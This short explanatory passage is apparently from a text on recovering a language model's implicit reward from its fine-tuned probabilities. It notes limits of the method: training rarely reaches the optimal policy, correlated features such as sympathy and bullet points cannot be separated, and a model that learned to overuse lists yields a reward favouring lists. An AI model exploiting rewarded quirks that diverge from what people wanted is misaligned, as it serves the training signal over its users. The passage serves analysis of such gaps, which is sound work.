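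The recovered reward is thus almost unique, but only if training reached the best policy for its reward. Few training runs reach it exactly, and for prompts unlike those in training, the change in probabilities also depends on how the network generalises. If sympathy and bullet points always occur together, we can't tell from the recovered numbers which of them earned the reward. A reward recovered from a model that learned to write too many lists will also favour lists, because it describes what the training rewarded, which may differ from what people wanted.
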